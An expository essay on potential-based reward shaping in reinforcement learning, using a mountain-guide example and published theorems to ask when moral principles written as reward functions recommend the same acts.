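# Potential-based reward shaping and the rewards that share optimal policies

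## Rewards, policies and moral principles written as rewards

If two moral principles always recommend the same acts, do they differ in any way that matters? Moral philosophers have usually asked this about whole traditions. A Kantian and a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their outcomes) may both hold that one ought to help a stranger in danger, the Kantian out of respect for persons and the consequentialist because of the good it does. Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* examines the possibility that such rivals agree on which acts are right and which are wrong, yet give incompatible explanations of why.

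Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent, usually a program or a robot, can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to what happens. Different rewards can make exactly the same behaviour best, and in many cases mathematicians can prove which ones do. For instance, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that if each state has a score, adding the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current state to the reward never changes which behaviour is best. If someone writes a moral principle as a reward, results of this kind identify a precise family of principles that require the same behaviour. One can then ask whether each difference within the family is idle, meaning that it makes no moral difference by some stated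 test.

### A task with two steps

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of starting in each state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

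A small example illustrates the terms. An agent can begin a job or decline it. Declining earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Beginning earns 0 and takes the agent to a second state, where it can finish the job for a reward of 10 or abandon it for a reward of 2. Both choices also end the task. When the task ends, the agent enters a terminal state, where it stays and gains no more reward. This two-step task involves no chance, though the definitions allow for it.

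The reward function, usually written R(s,a,s'), is a table that gives a number to each transition from a state *s* through an action *a* to a next state *s'*. The relevant entries here are 0 for beginning, 1 for declining, 10 for finishing and 2 for abandoning. The return is the sum of the rewards over a sequence of transitions, with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, beginning and then finishing has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, beginning and then abandoning has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and declining has a return of 1. An agent that considered only the next reward would decline, since 1 is more than 0, and would get a return of 1 instead of the 9 available from beginning and then finishing.

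A policy specifies which action to take in each state, including states that the agent will never reach by following it. So "decline, but if the job has begun, finish it" and "decline, but if the job has begun, abandon it" are different policies. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from each state under a policy. For the policy of beginning and then abandoning, it is 1.8 at the start and 2 once the job has begun. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and V* is its value function.

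To find the optimal policy one works backwards. The tool is the Q-function, Q(s,a), which gives the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. Under an optimal policy it satisfies

Q*(s,a) = expected value of [R(s,a,s') + γV*(s')].

Once the job has begun, finishing it is worth 10 and abandoning it is worth 2, so V* is 10. At the start, beginning the job is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and declining it is worth 1, so V* is 9. The optimal policy is to begin the job and finish it. The advantage of an action, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. It is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others.

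| State | Action | Reward | Q* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | begin | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Start | decline | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Begun | finish | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Begun | abandon | 2 | 2 | −8 |

Declining a job and abandoning it halfway have the same advantage, even though their rewards differ and many people would think abandoning it is worse. A list of the optimal actions alone would not show that the two advantages are equal.

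### Writing a principle as a reward

Suppose the agent is a mountain guide whose job is to bring a lost walker down to the valley. The reward measures how well the walker fares: 10 if the guide brings her down, 2 if he leaves her at a hut halfway, and 1 if he never sets out. This reward function expresses the welfare principle, "do what is best for the walker", and its optimal policy is to set out and bring her all the way down. Someone else may hold the desertion principle, that deserting a person in one's care is wrong in itself. A simple way to write this as a reward function is to lower the reward for leaving her at the hut from 2 to −5 and keep the others the same, which does not change the optimal policy. Both reward functions, including their numbers, are only illustrations.

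Some proposals in machine ethics already have this form. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe giving an agent a distinct reward function for the moral domain and counting an act as morally right if it belongs to the optimal policy. They call this the most natural and conservative way to represent morality in such an agent. They also distinguish two senses in which a step can be good, the local sense (its own reward is positive) and the global sense (it is part of the best policy). The guide's setting out is good only in the global sense, since it earns nothing by itself.

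Writing a moral principle as a reward, however, assumes that numbers can be attached to single transitions and added up over time, and that the right action is the one that maximises the expected sum. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) stresses how closely this resembles utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that produces the most good. The resemblance is real but easy to overstate, because a reward function can depend on the action itself, as the one for the desertion principle does, and its numbers need not measure happiness.

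Adding up rewards step by step requires more structure than most moral theories have. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that philosophical proposals about moral uncertainty typically do not consider decisions in sequence. They rank whole options, each of which corresponds to a possible world. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, summarise a theorem by Bowling and colleagues (2023) that such a ranking can be turned into rewards for single steps only if it satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. In effect, the fifth axiom requires that when the same event comes before two possible futures, the difference in value between them shrinks by exactly the factor γ. The event may add or subtract value of its own, but it cannot reverse the ranking of the two futures.

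Discounting needs a moral defence too. With γ at 0.9, the walker's safe return counts for 9 at the start instead of 10, only because it comes one step later. Giving equal weight to earlier and later goods requires γ = 1, but then the sum of rewards may grow without limit unless the task is sure to end. For the undiscounted case, Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, therefore adds the condition that under every policy the agent must, with probability 1, reach a state that it never leaves and where it gains no further reward.

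Knoks and Slavkovik raise a more philosophical objection to using a single number. They argue that moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and that we should expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added up. In a familiar example, a person can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still helps to explain why the person feels that an apology is due. If the reward for saving the child is, say, 100 minus 5 for the broken promise, the resulting 95 leads to the right action but keeps no record of the subtraction. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues, partly on such grounds, for several separate objectives, so that trade-offs between virtues stay visible. This seems a good reason to record how the number was calculated, but less clearly a reason to think that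 the number leads to the wrong choice.

### Absolute constraints and duties that depend on the past

Some principles give verdicts that no single numerical reward can reproduce. One example is an absolute prohibition on risking a particular outcome, whatever the benefit. Suppose the forbidden outcome has a reward of −1,000, and the guide must choose between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one worth 10 if all goes well. If *p* is the chance of disaster, the risky route is worth 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is more than 9 whenever *p* is below 1 in 1,010. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but cannot make it zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states more generally that if any chance of an outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative, then preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that for any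 lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Preferences that violate it cannot be represented by a single number, but these can be represented by a list of numbers in order of priority, where the second number matters only if the first is tied.

In any one finite environment, a single numerical reward can still enforce an absolute prohibition. The possible probabilities are fixed, so there is a smallest risk to worry about, and a large enough penalty will outweigh every benefit the environment offers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes work on "ethical embeddings" that uses this idea. An algorithm looks for the smallest weight on the moral part of the reward that still guarantees that every optimal policy is ethically optimal. That weight is specific to the environment, so the guarantee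 may fail if the agent moves to one with smaller risks or larger benefits. Because an absolute prohibition is meant to hold everywhere, some designers prefer to keep the norm out of the reward and impose it as a logical constraint on what the agent may do. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses this approach.

Duties that depend on the past are hard to write as rewards for another reason. Suppose the guide promised the walker's family to bring her down. The two-step task has one state called "begun", whether or not he made a promise, and the table has one number for abandoning her from there, so it cannot make desertion worse after a promise. The usual fix is to split the state into "begun after a promise" and "begun without a promise". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains how a reward machine does this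 systematically, by storing just enough about earlier events to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. The fix is quite natural for promises, since having promised is a fact about one's present situation, but the designer must know beforehand which parts of the past will matter.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) confirmed the suspicion that rewards cannot express some tasks. They considered three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey to an agent: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express in certain environments. One example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

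A simpler case shows why. Suppose a rule lets people drive on the left or the right, provided they keep to the same side throughout. For a reward function to express this rule, driving on the left everywhere and driving on the right everywhere must both be optimal. Both sides then have an advantage of zero on each stretch of road. Switching sides at every stretch therefore uses only zero-advantage actions, so it is also optimal, even though the rule forbids it. Any duty of consistency that leaves the choice of standard open has the same problem, such as a duty to mark all examination papers by one scale, strict or lenient. Here too, a memory of the first choice would solve the problem.

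Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, there were some sets that no reward function could express. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that strict priority between two objectives cannot be written as one reward outside degenerate cases, and neither can "satisfy this constraint, then maximise that". These results concern the whole ordering of policies from best to worst. They add that any single policy that involves no randomness and does not change over time can be made optimal by some reward function. A reward can therefore often specify what a strict principle requires in a given environment, while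 misrepresenting how the principle ranks the ways of falling short.

### Four tests for an idle difference

Whether two reward functions count as the same depends on what one wants to compute from them. In their study of reward learning, Skalse and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent relative to some object, such as the set of optimal policies, if both yield the same object. The idea also applies to moral principles, and it leads to four tests. None of the technical papers proposes them as tests of moral difference, so using them on moral principles needs its own defence.

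Two principles pass the *situation test* if they pick out the same right acts in the situation at hand. The welfare principle and the desertion principle pass it, since under both the guide should set out and finish. The difference between them doesn't matter to someone who trusts both and has to act today.

Two principles pass the *transfer test* if they make the same acts right in every situation. Philosophers call theories that pass it deontically equivalent. Suppose a storm makes taking the walker on from the hut worth −1 to her. Under the welfare principle, it is now right to leave her at the hut, because 2 is more than −1. Setting out is still right, because that plan is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the start. Under the desertion principle, it is wrong to leave her, because −5 is less than −1. Setting out is then worth only −0.9, so it is right to stay at home. The principles therefore disagree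 at both steps. The test has to specify the range of situations, because principles can agree throughout one range and disagree in a wider one. Abel and colleagues found a related difficulty for designers, which is that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

The *ranking test* goes beyond which acts are right and compares how principles order wrong acts and situations. In fair weather, the welfare principle gives declining and abandoning the same advantage, −8, while the desertion principle gives declining −8 and abandoning −15. The order reverses when whole courses of action are compared from the start. On the welfare principle, setting out and leaving the walker at the hut (1.8) is better than staying at home (1), but on the desertion principle it is much worse (−4.5 against 1). Both principles assign the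 same values to situations, 9 to the start and 10 to the job once begun. People who never do wrong might have no use for a ranking of wrong acts, but everyone else can use one to decide how much to blame someone or what to do when the best course is unavailable.

Two principles pass the *explanation test* if they agree on why the right acts are right. This test is the hardest to pass and the only one that a reward table cannot settle. Two people can write down identical tables, one because the entries measure the walker's welfare and the other because they measure what the guide owes her as a person. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. A reward function records at most the result of these. Knoks and Slavkovik similarly object that "it maximized the reward"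 is an uninformative justification for what an artificial agent does.

Abel and Ho treat the numbers in a reward function as syntax, like the words of a sentence, and hold that their meaning lies in the preferences over behaviour that they express. Two utility functions that rank everything the same way then mean the same thing, as an active sentence and its passive counterpart do, so one might deny that the explanation test measures anything. This is plausible for goals, which serve to direct behaviour, but it does not settle the matter for moral theories. Baumann holds that a moral theory should explain our judgements about particular cases as well as account for them. On his view, two theories could agree in every verdict and one could still be mistaken about what makes the acts right. Someone who thinks that morality consists only of verdicts will stop at the transfer test or the ranking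 test, but needs an argument for stopping there. The reward formalism cannot show that explanations do not matter, because it leaves them out from the beginning.

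## The bicycle that rode in circles and the shaping theorem

These tests require pairs of reward functions that provably make the same behaviour optimal. The best-known way to produce such pairs grew out of a practical problem. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a learning agent gets little feedback, so designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress. Engineers call this reward shaping, after a term from behavioural psychology. The designer intends the extra rewards only as hints, but the agent treats them like any other reward and maximises the total.

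### A bonus for riding towards the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to keep its balance and then ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their account, quoted by Klassen, they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each circle it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away. The learning algorithm had worked properly, because circling was a good way to earn the reward the researchers had specified.

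Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four places with a goal at the far end. Each step between neighbouring places earns −1 in either direction, and the step from the fourth place to the goal earns 100, with no discounting. A bonus of 3 is then added for every step between places that leads towards the goal, so a step forward earns 2 while a step back still earns −1. Going straight from the first place to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. A step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the agent to where it was. Making a hundred such trips before going to the goal raises the total to 206, and making a thousand raises it to 1,106. Any plan that reaches the goal can therefore be improved by adding more of these trips first.

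Discounting limits the total reward from the loop, though the limit may be high. With γ at 0.9, shuttling forever between the first two places is worth about 5.8 and riding straight to the goal about 78.3, so riding to the goal is still the better policy despite the bonus. With γ at 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and riding straight only about 106.

A moral principle can have the same fault. Suppose someone counts every sincere apology as a moral gain but does not count the offence as a loss. On that principle, a person who offends people and apologises does better than one who never offends anyone.

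The bicycle problem disappears if riding away from the goal loses as much bonus as riding towards it gains. Klassen gives the four places scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a score of 9, and adds the change in score to the reward of each step. A step forward now gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, and a step back gives −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus. Ng and colleagues generalized this fix into a theorem, and they trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

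### The theorem and two proofs

A potential function Φ gives a number to each state, as the scores did in the row of places. Ng and colleagues consider a new reward R' = R + F, where the added part is

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Adding a reward of this kind is called potential-based shaping. The action *a* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the added reward depends only on the state the agent left and the state it reached. The theorem is that R' and R have the same optimal policies. It holds for any transition probabilities and any original reward, so a designer can choose Φ without knowing anything about the environment, subject to conditions on very large potentials and on the end of the task.

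The shortest proof adds up the bonuses along a course of events that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) in the opening bracket and loses γΦ(s₁) in the next. It gains γ²Φ(s₂) there and loses the same amount in the bracket after that. The sum closes up like a telescope, and only its two ends remain. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it for a course of N steps,

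return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N).

If the last term is zero or shrinks to zero, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s₀), from the return of every course that starts in s₀. Where chance plays a part, it subtracts Φ(s₀) from every expected return too. In both cases, the best option stays the same.

This argument applies to bad policies as well as good ones. Take any state *s*, any action *a* and any policy for the steps that follow. All the possible courses of events begin in *s*, so each return falls by Φ(s), and their average does too:

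Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Subtracting the value from the Q-function cancels Φ(s), so shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. For example, an action that is half a point worse than the best one remains half a point worse. Klassen concludes from this that a policy close to optimal under the shaped reward is equally close under the original one.

The other proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, never looks at a whole course of events. It starts from the equation that Q* satisfies, known as the Bellman equation, with V*(s') written out as a maximum:

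Q*(s,a) = expected value of [R(s,a,s') + γ max Q*(s',a')],

where the maximum is over the actions *a'* available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets on the right, add γΦ(s') and take it away again. Because Φ(s') is the same for every action *a'*, the part taken away can go inside the maximum:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s'))].

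The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward R'. If we write Q' for Q* − Φ, the line becomes

Q'(s,a) = expected value of [R'(s,a,s') + γ max Q'(s',a')],

which is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q' is the optimal Q-function there. It differs from Q* by an amount that is the same for all actions in a state, and the best action under one is therefore the best under the other.

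To check this on the two-step task, let Φ be 5 once the job has begun and 0 everywhere else, with γ at 0.9. With shaping, beginning the job earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and declining still earns 1. Finishing earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, and abandoning earns 2 + 0 − 5 = −3.

| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped Q* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | begin | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
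| Start | decline | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Begun | finish | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Begun | abandon | 2 | −3 | −3 | −8 |

Shaping lowers the value of having begun from 10 to 5, but the value of the start is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 because Φ is zero there. The advantages match the original ones in every row. They also match if the storm from the guide's example breaks and taking the walker on becomes worth −1. Once the guide is out, the shaped rewards are then −6 for taking her on and −3 for leaving her at the hut, so he should leave her. Setting out is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8, the same as without shaping.

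### Other bonuses

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F is not a discounted difference of potentials for any Φ, then there is some transition function and some reward function R for which adding F changes the optimal policy. They qualify this in their abstract with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Such an F may well be harmless in all the environments that a designer cares about.

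A bonus of 3 for setting out that is never subtracted later does not change the guide's best choice in fair weather. Setting out and finishing is worth 12 instead of 9, and staying at home is still worth 1. But if the weather is so bad that taking the walker on is worth −1 and leaving her at the hut is worth 0, setting out is worth 0 without the bonus, and the guide should stay at home. With the bonus, setting out is worth 3, so he goes. With the potential of 5 instead, setting out would still be worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (0 − 5) = 0, and he would stay at home.

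Suppose a task has an end and a bonus depends only on the states before and after each step. If the bonus is not a potential difference, we can construct an environment in which it makes the agent prefer a worse route. From a state s₁, the agent can either end the task at once or pass through another state s₂ and end it from there. If the discounted total of the bonuses is the same on both routes for every choice of s₁ and s₂, the bonus is a potential difference, with Φ(s) equal to minus the bonus for ending the task from s. Otherwise, the totals differ for some pair of states. Suppose the detour collects 2 more. In an environment where these two routes are the only options and the direct route's ordinary reward is 1 higher, the direct route is better by 1 until the bonus is added, which makes the detour better by 1.

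The same construction shows that a bonus that depends on the action can change the optimal policy. If both actions lead to the same next state and the one with the smaller bonus has a slightly higher ordinary reward, that action is optimal without the bonuses, but the other is optimal with them. The desertion principle's penalty of 7 for leaving the walker at the hut is an example. Finishing and abandoning both end the task, but only abandoning incurs the penalty, so the penalty could make the wrong act optimal in the storm.

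According to Grześ, the published proofs of the converse rely on handmade environments of this sort. He adds that someone who knows the transition probabilities can use them to design a harmless bonus that is not based on a potential. Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which changes of reward are harmless in a given environment, and many of these are not potential differences. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning on robots have relied on direct bonuses, which lack the theorem's guarantee.

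### Where the potentials end

The telescoping proof set aside the last term, γᴺΦ(s_N). In a task that never ends, this term tends to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, meaning that their absolute values never exceed some fixed number. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) state this condition in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The potentials are always bounded when there are finitely many states.

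An example with two endless corridors shows what the condition excludes. An agent can enter corridor A for a reward of 0 or corridor B for a reward of 0.5, and neither gives any further reward, so B is better. Let the potential be zero at the start and throughout B, and let it be 1/γⁿ at the *n*th place in A. Stepping into A then earns a bonus of γ × 1/γ = 1. Each later step in A earns γ × 1/γⁿ⁺¹ − 1/γⁿ = 0, because the potential grows just fast enough to cancel the discounting. The agent therefore never gives the bonus back, and A becomes the better choice.

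In tasks that end, the condition is that every terminal state has a potential of zero. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The guide has the same problem if the hut keeps a potential of 10 after the job is over. Leaving the walker there then earns 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is more than the 10 for bringing her down.

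Grześ also gives a third proof of the theorem, by linear programming, which makes the reason easy to see. It amounts to counting how often the agent enters and leaves each state, with later visits counting for less. Each arrival adds the state's discounted potential and each departure subtracts its potential, and for most states these cancel. The agent leaves its starting state once without having arrived there, which accounts for the −Φ(s₀). It arrives in a terminal state and never leaves, so if that state has a potential, nothing cancels it. He points out that Ng and colleagues dealt with the shaping rewards inside goal states but left open the potential of those states, which enters the shaping reward for the step into them. In earlier work he had proposed a bonus of zero for the final step, but the same problem then arises one step earlier, because the states just before the end can have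 unequal potentials.

If γ is 1 and the task is sure to end, all terminal states can safely share a nonzero potential, as the goal in Klassen's row does with its score of 9. If γ is below 1, this is no longer safe, because the shared potential counts for more the sooner the agent stops. If every terminal state in the two-step task has a potential of 100, declining is worth 1 + 90 = 91, while beginning and finishing is worth 9 + 81 = 90. The condition also applies to tasks that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The state where a run stops counts as terminal for that run and needs a potential of zero there, though it can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in other runs.

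Bonuses cancel around a closed loop only without discounting, although people often explain the theorem by saying that they always cancel and that riding in circles therefore earns nothing. With discounting, a loop of N steps from a state *s* back to itself earns a total bonus of (γᴺ − 1)Φ(s), which is negative when Φ(s) is positive and positive when Φ(s) is negative. The simplest loop is standing still. If γ is 0.9 and the potential of the state is −10, each step of standing still earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and standing there forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Ending the task at once also earns 10, since the agent moves from a potential of −10 to one of 0, and so does standing still for a while before ending it. The agent gains no advantage from the loop because every other course from that state earns the same total bonus.

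The undiscounted bonus Φ(s') − Φ(s) sums to zero around every loop, but when γ is below 1 it can change which policy is optimal. In the two-step task, it gives the guide 5 for setting out and takes away 5 one step later. Discounted to the start, that later 5 is worth only 4.5, so the guide gains 0.5. If staying at home were worth 9.2, he should stay, because setting out is worth only 9. The bonus would raise the value of setting out to 9.5, so he would leave.

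### Potentials that depend on time or on the action

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allowed the potential to change while the agent is learning. Their bonus is γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t), where *t* and *t'* are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. After discounting, the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on reaching it, even if the state's potential has since changed. The sum therefore telescopes as before, and each Q-value falls by the potential of the current state at the current time. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the potential does not have to converge before the agent can, contrary to earlier opinion, and ran agents with random potentials that never converged. By the same argument, shaping with several agents preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing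 only its own policy. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) introduced potentials that depend on the action, so that a designer could give advice about what to do as well as where to be. As Behboudian and colleagues explain, the bonus becomes γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a), and the Q-value of each action falls by Φ(s,a). Because this amount can differ between actions in the same state, the wrong action may have the highest shaped Q-value. Suppose that finishing the guide's job has a potential of 9 and abandoning it has a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are then 1 for finishing and 2 for abandoning. The theorem applies only if the agent adds the potentials back before it chooses, which restores the values to 10 and 2.

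Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to go further in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* by converting any advice, given as an arbitrary bonus, into a potential that would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their algorithm learns a potential over states and actions whose resulting bonus reproduces the advice. They claimed that if the potential started at zero, the agent could skip the step of adding it back.

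Behboudian and colleagues, with Harutyunyan among them, found the error. The shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the current potential, which the algorithm keeps changing, and the starting value of zero corrects only the first step. They tested this on a grid of four squares with bad advice in the form of a bonus for moving away from the goal. The agent that used the original method never settled on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more. An agent that added back the current potential did settle on it, but the correction removed the gain in learning speed that the advice was meant to provide. Their replacement method leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choices towards the advice by an amount that fades to zero.

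The converse theorem makes this failure less surprising. A bonus that faithfully reproduces arbitrary advice will sometimes not be a difference of state potentials, even if the advice is called a potential, and then it changes the optimal policy in some environment.

### Moral considerations in the form of a potential

Ng and colleagues were writing about training, and applying their result to moral principles takes a further argument. Suppose an ideal agent knows the probabilities of everything that can happen and always follows an optimal policy. Suppose also that one principle is a reward function R, and that another adds to R a consideration that enters only as a potential difference. The ideal agent acts the same under both principles in every environment with these states, because the theorem holds for any transition probabilities and any R. The two principles therefore pass the situation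 test and the transfer test.

If the added consideration is not a potential difference, the converse theorem implies that the two principles have different optimal policies in some environment. That environment may need rewards outside the original principle's range, such as rewards above 10 if its maximum is 10. With that proviso, an added consideration can change what an ideal agent should do if and only if it is not a potential difference.

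The guide's table shows an example of such a consideration. Someone might hold that the guide deserves credit just for setting out to help, and that once he is out he owes the walker something. With a potential of 5, this view makes the reward for setting out 4.5 and lowers the reward for everything he can do afterwards by 5. Setting out, which was neutral, is now good in Knoks and Slavkovik's local sense, and leaving the walker at the hut has gone from good to bad. These changes look like serious moral disagreements with the plain welfare principle, but the two views always recommend the same acts. The sign of a single reward is therefore poor evidence of what a principle requires. The two views may still differ on the explanation test, since a person can sincerely believe that setting out is good in itself.

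It is unclear how many real moral considerations have this form, which requires the credit to be taken back later. Someone who admires brave beginnings will probably want the guide to keep his credit after the walker is safely home, and will object to taking 5 points off a completed rescue. That view is closer to the bonus of 3 for setting out, which led the guide to set out in hopeless weather. Such a bonus can change what people should do, however small it is.

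The condition on terminal states also excludes the common view that it matters how things stand at the end, for example that one dies with one's debts paid or reconciled with one's family. This view gives different values to different final states, and those values can affect choices made long before. Considerations about temporary standing fit the condition better. If being in debt lowers a person's moral position, repayment restores it by the same amount, and no effect remains at the end, then the debt has the form of a potential and does not change what the ideal agent chooses. Anyone who believes that debts give people reasons to act must therefore mean something more by a debt.

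*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) describes a system for making agents behave ethically that is useful for comparison. The system starts with a reward function that covers only the task, such as fetching something quickly. Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever the goal, and they use records of human actions to estimate how likely people are to take each action in each state. If people almost never take an action and the agent takes it more often than they do, the agent receives a penalty. If people nearly always take an action and the agent takes it less often, it receives a bonus. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones.

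This is shaping in the broad sense of adding rewards, but it isn't potential-based. The bonus depends on the action and is not subtracted when the agent leaves the state. It also depends on the agent's current policy, so it changes as the agent learns. Wu and Lin do not cite the theorem, and its guarantee would have defeated their purpose, because they call the original reward "defective" and want the agent to stop doing what is optimal under it.

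In one of Wu and Lin's experiments, a robot crosses a room of ten by ten squares to fetch milk. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for any other step. The room contains sixteen babies, five of them crying. Entering a square with a crying baby comforts it, and entering a square with a quiet baby hurts it, but neither affects the reward. With ethics shaping, the robot comforted more crying babies and hurt fewer quiet ones, and its learning was not noticeably slower. Wu and Lin simulated the human data with random walks that followed the ethical rules 95 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore evidence that their bonus can pass on rules that are in the data, but it does not test whether records of ordinary human conduct contain such rules.

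By Wu and Lin's count, 48,620 routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps, and the original reward ranks them all equally, including those that run over babies. A potential-based bonus does not alter any advantage, so it would have left these routes tied and could not have made the robot prefer one that hurts nobody. In another experiment, a car can pick up elderly people with dementia who have wandered into traffic, but reaching them often means changing lanes, and the original reward favours driving straight. With ethics shaping, the car rescued many more of them and earned slightly less of the original reward, a loss that Wu and Lin consider reasonable.

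## All the rewards with the same optimal policies, and the choice of second best

Potential-based shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. A designer who only wants to keep the same actions optimal doesn't need to preserve the advantages, because a suboptimal action stays suboptimal however much worse it becomes. Skalse and colleagues determined exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the set of optimal actions in a given environment.

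### Every reward that keeps the same acts optimal

Let R be the original reward function and R' a new one. By the definition that Skalse and colleagues give, R' comes from R by an optimality-preserving transformation if some function Ψ gives a number to each state such that, for every state *s* and action *a*,

expected value of [R'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality if *a* is optimal under R, and only then.

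The left-hand side is the agent's expected return if it takes action *a*, collects the new reward and then receives Ψ(s') for the state it reaches. It equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal under R and is smaller for all others. Its maximum over actions is therefore Ψ(s), and this statement is the Bellman equation for R'. That equation has only one bounded solution, so Ψ must be the optimal value function under R', a step that Skalse (2025) spells out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The optimal actions under R' are those that attain the maximum, which are the same actions that were optimal under R.

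Conversely, if two reward functions have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of the new one satisfies the condition and can serve as Ψ. Together, the two directions prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in an environment if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation (Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues).

We can also use the definition to construct such rewards. We choose any number for each state, with zero for terminal states, then give each optimal act the reward that makes the two sides equal and every other act any lower reward. In the two-step task, with γ at 0.9, let Ψ be 0 at the start and −4 once the job has begun. The reward must then be 0 − 0.9 × (−4) = 3.6 for beginning and −4 for finishing. It can be anything below 0 for declining, say −1, and anything below −4 for abandoning, say −100. These rewards are very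 different from the original 0, 10, 1 and 2, and they penalise completing the job. Beginning and then finishing is still optimal, because it is worth 3.6 − 3.6 = 0 from the start, compared with −1 for declining, and finishing gives −4, compared with −100 for abandoning.

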